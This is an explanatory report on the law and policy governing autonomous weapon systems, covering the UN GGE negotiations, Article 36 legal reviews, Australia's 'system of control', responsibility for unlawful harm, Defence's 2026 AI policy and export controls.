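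Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019) reports that one contributor to a GGE session in March 2019 said IHL had not been enough to deal with cluster munitions until states agreed a treaty banning them, and was unlikely to be enough for AWS. The ICRC published the standard guide to legal reviews and still promotes them, but it also wants new law. In March 2026 it called clear and binding prohibitions and restrictions an "urgent humanitarian and legal priority".

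Liivoja replies that reviews and a treaty are not alternatives, because a state that joined a treaty on AWS would still need legal reviews to find out whether each of its weapons complied. He argues that a ban on unpredictable AWS would be much harder to apply than the ban on anti-personnel mines, which are simple devices with a short treaty definition, so that even basic legal advice at the time of purchase may be enough to identify one. He concludes that new rules would have negligible effect without effective national reviews.

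The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that the group's chair revised between sessions, supports him. It would prohibit the use of an AWS whose effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. Nobody can tell whether the rule covers a weapon without testing it and then making a legal judgement about the results.

In a paper for the GGE's November 2017 meeting, the group Article 36 (2017) proposed stronger national reviews as one way to implement a future treaty on human control. Its ideas for improving reviews resemble the Queensland themes, including expertise from several disciplines, further review when new evidence of harm appears, and publication of some results.

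Liivoja shows in his reply that a treaty would need reviews, but not that reviews make a treaty unnecessary. He accepts that states' differing interpretations of the law inevitably affect the outcome of reviews. A treaty could narrow those differences. Under existing law, for instance, a reviewer could approve an AWS that targets people because it distinguishes soldiers from civilians well enough. A treaty banning such weapons would remove that option. The dispute is therefore largely about who should set the limit, which better review procedures cannot settle, although they would make either answer work better.

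Governments' private views may be less divided than this suggests. Blanchard and Goussac (2025) interviewed officials from every UN regional group for the SIPRI study *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They found that states weigh many considerations they rarely mention in public, so the debate can falsely appear to be a simple choice for or against a treaty. The study is not fully independent of the Queensland work, because Goussac co-wrote the two Sydney reports and Liivoja commented on the study.

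### Where the GGE stands

The GGE finished its three-year mandate on 4 September 2026 by adopting a final report by consensus. The report contains "elements" for a possible instrument but leaves the instrument's legal status undecided. At a preparatory meeting the following week for the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, called the elements a "monumental result", according to a UN transcript. Austria's delegate welcomed the agreement but complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Russia still saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

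The review conference endorsed the elements in November and gave the GGE until 2028 to turn them into an instrument. The fullest account of the decision is *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), from the Japanese news outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun. The GGE will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and will recommend whether states should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. The United States had asked for a non-binding document, which states could revise easily and apply without waiting for ratification. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states wanted a draft protocol within a year.

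*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, saw the result as a "significant step forward", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it the lowest common denominator. Nearly 100 countries had supported negotiations on a binding ban. In October a committee of the UN General Assembly had voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the Convention's members to negotiate. Unlike the General Assembly, the GGE cannot decide by majority, so any one of the five states that voted no, including the United States and Russia, could block a recommendation for a protocol in 2028 if it takes part in the GGE.

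The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the ICRC had already pointed out that the elements mostly restate general rules of international humanitarian law. The elements omit the two bans the ICRC wants, on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour users cannot predict.

The GGE's language on legal reviews has become more specific since 2019. One of the 11 guiding principles of that year repeated most of Article 36 and did not mention autonomous weapons. The 2023 report referred to them directly and said reviewers should consider a weapon's technical performance, intended use, tasks and types of target. The rolling text of December 2025 added that states should review any modification that significantly changes an AWS's expected effects or how it identifies, selects or engages targets. That test is close to Buchan's view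 that only a material change calls for a new review.

The same draft encouraged states to share review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. It said states "should" conduct reviews, in addition to their existing legal obligations. Parties to Additional Protocol I would remain bound by Article 36, but the sentence would not impose a new duty on other states. The draft set no minimum performance standard for weapons and did not require reviewers to be independent or to publish anything. Drafts listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, show that delegations revised the text again in June and September 2026, so the elements states endorsed in November may differ in detail.

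## Control, responsibility and export after a review

A favourable legal review establishes that armed forces can field an autonomous weapon lawfully, but commanders may still use it unlawfully, and somebody then has to decide who is responsible. In a 2019 paper for the GGE, Australia used the term "system of control" for the controls it applies to the use of force before and after the review.

### Australia's system of control

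In her April 2024 article *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI*, Sanders explains how the system would work for AWS. In the first of its nine stages, the government sets strategic priorities through documents such as white papers and AI strategies, which guide the military's purchases and, broadly, how it may use them. Later stages include testing and legal review before a weapon enters service, then the rules of engagement and targeting directives that limit its use in operations. Lessons from after-action evaluation feed back into the earlier stages. The whole process may take decades.

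Sanders uses the example of a rifle to show that even a simple weapon goes through such controls. Before a soldier fires it, the government has decided to buy it, testers have confirmed that it performs as expected and meets legal standards, and the soldier has learned how to use it and its limits. Orders then control when and how the soldier may fire.

Sanders concludes that the law does not necessarily require direct human control at the moment of attack, and that a fully autonomous weapon with the right design and limits on deployment could lawfully carry out lethal strikes without human intervention after the decision to deploy it. She accepts that proportionality is not a mathematical calculation and that the value of a strike changes with the time, the place and the military situation. She therefore proposes a restriction, set during programming or deployment, that stops the weapon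 from striking when those factors cannot be adequately assessed.

### Human control over each attack

The Australian Human Rights Commission takes a stricter view. Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues* quotes its argument that governments should prohibit lethal military technology that cannot work with an informed human in the loop. This person would scrutinise the machine's proposals and know about biases, including people's tendency to trust machines too much. The Commission also says AI arguably cannot comply with the rule of proportionality, because it cannot understand the intrinsic value of human life.

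Sanders's approach partly answers the second argument, since people would make the judgement before launch and the machine would apply the limits they set. But that judgement can go out of date. If a commander sends an AWS to attack artillery in an empty valley, refugees might enter the valley an hour later. A supervisor watching through the weapon's sensors could stop the attack, but without one, the system itself would have to detect the refugees and abort. Sanders's position is therefore strongest for short missions in places that change little, such as the open sea, and weakest for long searches near civilians.

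Human approval of each attack can also be an empty formality. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, cites reports that Israeli personnel took about twenty seconds to approve a target suggested by Lavender. The Israeli military disputes the reporting and says its systems assist human analysis. If the reports are accurate, a person took part in every decision but exercised little judgement. The Commission's word "informed" addresses only part of this problem, because a person also needs time to consider the information.

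Not all supporters of "meaningful human control" demand human approval of each attack. According to The Cove, 42 states advocated meaningful human control in a joint statement to the GGE in September 2025, and Australia was not among them. Sanders presents the system of control as a way to put meaningful human control into practice. Much of her disagreement with the Commission is about when people must exercise that control.

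### The missing standards

Sanders finds two weaknesses in the system of control. First, it mostly describes how a modern military already acquires and uses weapons. That makes it cheap and easy to understand, but it also means a defence ministry could adopt it in a "facile" way, without spending anything on the particular problems of autonomy. Second, it spreads legal checks across a weapon's life, so each person involved may assume that someone else has dealt with the law.

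Sanders wants governments to assign responsibilities clearly and set specific legal standards at each stage. Testers can measure how often a bullet hits its target within a certain distance, but an autonomous weapon system needs standards for several tasks, including whether its software correctly recognises the objects it may strike and whether it aborts when something else appears within the area the weapon would damage. The government must also decide how much legal risk to accept and identify which rules depend so heavily on context that a person has to apply them in real time.

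Restrictions from one stage must also carry over to the next. If a reviewer approves a weapon only for certain uses, the rules of engagement and targeting directives must describe those uses in more detail than they would for an ordinary weapon. Sanders calls the system a "useful scaffold" and says Australia must still set the standards, but she does not propose them herself.

Sanders reports that people from the Australian government, universities and the defence industry took a similar view at a conference hosted by the University of Queensland. They found the system useful for thinking about human control but wanted detail on the standards, how the checks fit together and which legal tasks a machine may perform.

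The group published two workshop reports on these problems in 2024. Sanders, Sam Hartridge and Liivoja wrote *Assurance for military systems incorporating Artificial Intelligence*. Assurance means producing evidence that a system will perform as required. Sanders, Cavdarski and Liivoja wrote *Responsibility for military autonomous systems*.

Speaking in a private capacity at a parliamentary hearing in March 2024, Sanders said that when a targeting process combines several systems, each needs independent assurance that it meets the required standard before anyone relies on it. Testing each system separately is not enough, however, because errors accumulate. If three systems work in sequence, each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only about 86% of the time. Her article allows for this by examining how each accepted risk contributes to the overall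 risk.

### Who is responsible for unlawful harm

In their 2021 article for the Lieber Institute, Sanders and Copeland divide responsibility among the state, the people who use the weapon and those who design or make it. The state has the broadest duties. It must train its forces in IHL, give commanders access to legal advisers and repress violations. For an AWS, this means operators, commanders and lawyers must understand what the system can and cannot do, and when to intervene.

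A state that skips its legal review, or sets the standard too low, risks deploying an unlawful weapon and having to pay compensation for the resulting deaths and destruction. Sanders and Copeland also mention the international fact-finding commission under Additional Protocol I, which could examine how a state conducted its review and what the review found, though states have rarely considered using it.

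Individual commanders must take feasible precautions. Sanders and Copeland think that any assessment of what is reasonable should take account of the commander's reliance on a function that a person used to perform. They describe a commander who deploys an AWS designed to recognise civilians, knowing that it cannot do so in the environment where it is used, and the weapon kills civilians. They ask, without answering, whether the commander had the mental element for the war crime of wilful killing.

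The default test is in Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court. It requires intent and knowledge, although Sanders and Copeland quote it as "intent or knowledge". A person intends an act if they mean to do it, and a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. In the 2014 appeal of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, the court interpreted this awareness as virtual certainty, so knowing that a consequence might occur is not enough.

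The commander in the example meant to deploy the weapon. If the commander also wanted civilians to die, the mental element is clear. If not, the result depends on what the commander knew about the area as well as the weapon. Sending the system into a crowded market to attack any adult it detects would make civilian deaths virtually certain, so a court could probably find intent. Sending it into a desert where a herder might pass would be a risk, perhaps a reckless one, but would probably not satisfy Article 30.

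Whether a commander can be convicted also depends on the charge and the court. The provision on wilful killing that Sanders and Copeland cite applies only in international armed conflicts and covers only people protected by the Geneva Conventions. A prosecutor could instead charge the commander with intentionally attacking civilians, but would have to prove that the commander directed the attack at them. The tribunal that tried Galić accepted recklessness as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians, so a court applying that standard could convict in cases where the International Criminal Court would not.

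Sanders and Copeland are least certain about the responsibility of designers and manufacturers. They say it is unsettled whether negligence or product liability law applies in armed conflict. Criminal responsibility is hard to establish because a programmer may have finished work years before an attack, without knowing that the software would be used in a weapon. Cases about self-driving cars offer little help, since the presence of a human driver has generally shifted responsibility away from the developer. Sanders and Copeland ask what should happen if a hidden design flaw, such as ethnic bias in the data, causes a violation that the commander could not have foreseen.

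They compare this spread of responsibility to that in aerial bombing, which has been criticised because many people each contribute to a strike. With an AWS, the group is larger and includes people far from the armed forces. SIPRI (2022) also found that the policy debate had paid little attention to how people would be held responsible in practice for violations involving AWS. Its report concentrates on state responsibility and individual criminal responsibility.

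Liivoja told the parliamentary inquiry that state responsibility still applies when no individual had the intent needed for a crime. This provides a route to compensation but does not punish anyone. The Human Rights Commission warned the same inquiry of a "responsibility vacuum". State responsibility fills only part of that gap, and victims may struggle to use it if they must rely on their own government to bring the claim.

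### The submission to Parliament

The inquiry examined the Department of Defence's annual report for 2022–23, with AI and autonomous weapons as one of its themes. Sanders, Hartridge, Liivoja, Natalie Nunn, Walker-Munro and Wolf wrote the group's submission, according to the University of Queensland. They said Defence's management of AI had been "confused and convoluted" from a policy perspective. They asked for more public consultation and greater transparency about who was responsible for the policy. They also wanted Australia to take a more active role, alongside its allies, in regulating autonomy.

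The Parliament of Australia's *Inquiry into the Department of Defence Annual Report 2022-23* (2024) reports that the Defence Subcommittee completed its work in November 2024. The report's chapter on AI records the group's criticism, but in its own comments the committee neither says whether it agreed nor mentions the requests for transparency and consultation.

The committee found existing IHL, in particular Article 36, adequate to regulate AI in weapons, and said state responsibility would still apply if no individual was responsible. The Human Rights Commission had objected that reviews lack transparency and that no mechanism makes states conduct them. The committee said other evidence had persuaded it, but it did not answer those objections.

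On practical matters it came closer to Sanders's evidence. It said Defence would need ways to test and verify systems before they enter service, designs that reduce excessive trust in machines, and training in what the systems cannot do.

### Defence's 2026 policy

The Australian Department of Defence published a general AI policy, *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (copyright 2025), in March 2026. It covers AI from research to decommissioning, in office work as well as in weapons. It mentions the parliamentary inquiry in a footnote but does not cite Sanders or the Queensland group. Its overlap with her proposals is not evidence that she influenced it.

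The policy addresses diffused accountability most fully. Each AI capability must have an Accountable Officer, an identifiable official who answers for it at its current stage. When responsibility passes to another officer, for example as a system enters service, Defence must document the transfer. Before the transfer, the outgoing officer must record and accept the system's risks, limitations and controls, and tell the next officer about them. Earlier officials remain accountable for their own contributions.

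These records could matter in a case like the one Sanders and Copeland describe. A written warning that a system cannot recognise civilians in smoke would be good evidence that a commander who received it knew about the problem. But accountability within Defence is different from criminal responsibility, and naming an officer does not prove intent. The policy's examples of Accountable Officers are people who manage or design equipment, and it does not set out how to divide responsibility between them and the commander who orders an attack.

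The policy restates the Article 36 duty and requires staff to seek legal advice as early as possible when studying, developing or buying AI for a weapon. It does not require a person to approve each attack. The Accountable Officer chooses a suitable "control model", which can range from direct human oversight to machines working with other machines.

Whether Defence avoids superficial adoption will depend on money and staff. The policy relies on adjusting existing controls and creating new ones as needed, and makes a Defence AI centre responsible for developing ways to monitor compliance. The policy sets aside no resources for the legal problems of autonomy.

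The policy does not provide the measurable legal standards that Sanders asked for. It requires AI to perform reliably in "well-defined use cases", but gives no error rate or method for setting one, and does not identify any legal judgement that people must always make themselves. Such figures may not belong in a general policy, and Defence could set them in classified instructions or in the doctrine it is still reviewing.

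Commanders nevertheless need more specific guidance. The article on The Cove describes an officer with ninety seconds to decide on a target recommended by an ally's AI, and argues that published Australian doctrine has no settled standard for that decision. It proposes a framework with a procedure for each combination of targeting phase, available time and the AI's role. The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (2026) calls for audits of high-stakes decisions made with AI, and for points at which a system must wait for human review.

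### Exporting autonomous systems

Most of the system of control assumes that one state runs every stage. But once Australia exports a weapon, the buyer trains the operators, writes the rules of engagement and evaluates the attacks. Australia can influence later use mainly through its decision on the export permit.

In *Australia's defense export control regime and critical technologies*, Sanders (2024) argues that the export permit system does not suit AI. The system centres on the Defence and Strategic Goods List, which covers military goods and "dual-use" goods, meaning commercial products with military uses. Lists work best for physical objects with fixed purposes, but AI software is easy to copy and adapt, much of it is open source, and nobody controls the data used to train it for military tasks. Sanders gives the example of pastry-recognition software that developers adapted within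 a year to find cancer cells. A limit built into an exported system therefore cannot guarantee that the buyer will use it lawfully.

Narrow definitions create another gap. The list controls certain systems for monitoring internet traffic only if they can analyse, extract and index communications and were specially designed to search for individuals and map their relationships. A product that achieves much the same result in another way may escape control. The European Union can also control unlisted cyber-surveillance products when their intended use may involve internal repression or serious violations of human rights or IHL. Sanders prefers this focus on intended use for technology that changes quickly.

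Sanders recommends that Australia look more closely at who will receive a product and what they will do with it. Officials must already consider the risk of serious human rights abuses, but only as one of several factors. She suggests making some of those risks an absolute bar to export. That would give clearer protection, but almost any military product carries some risk of abuse, so the law would need a threshold for how serious and how likely the abuse must be. She thinks Australia could readily make this change, because the export office says it already assesses every application case by case, but she acknowledges it would need significant extra resources.

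Her article is inconsistent about how much needs to change. She writes that minor amendments would allow the existing system to cope with new technology, but she also proposes moving away from a static list and warns against merely incremental reform. Adding an end-use test to the list would be a modest change, but the country-specific controls she also suggests, modelled on sanctions, would be a much larger one and could harm trade with China.

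An independent review found in 2018 that the law did not adequately control emerging technology. A second review, the Australian Department of Defence's *Independent Review of the Defence Trade Controls Act 2012* (2024), reached the defence minister in December 2023 with ten recommendations. Parliament passed an amending Act on 27 March 2024, according to the department's *Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024 and Defence Trade Legislation Amendment Regulations* (2024). Sanders's article had appeared about a month earlier.

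Sanders described the 2023 proposal to amend the law as almost solely about protecting access to controlled technology. Such protection could help with software, which people can share without shipping anything. In December 2024 the framework still had the structure she criticised, centred on a goods list with separate military end-use provisions for unlisted items (Australian Department of Defence, *Export Control Changes Compiled Deep Dive Materials*, 2024).

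Outsiders cannot easily check how officials use these powers. Sanders's main concern in *How much do we know about Australia's weapons export to Israel* (2023) is that the government does not publish details of the permits it approves. She returned to the subject in a September 2024 article reposted by johansen.se (2024). The export office had finalised more than 4,000 permits in 2023–24, and the estimated value of permits issued exceeded A$100 billion. Unlike other countries, she wrote, Australia did not specify exactly what types of goods it had approved, and it did not report how many permits companies had used. The government usually resisted requests for more information, citing security or commercial confidentiality.

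Some secrecy is reasonable, since details of a sale could reveal a buyer's military plans. Publishing broad categories of goods and destinations would reveal less and help outsiders see whether Australia was exporting autonomous systems and to whom. In 2025 the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Paper Promises, Real Weapons* still called for greater transparency and traceability, citing Australian components in the F-35 fighter jets that Israel used in Gaza.
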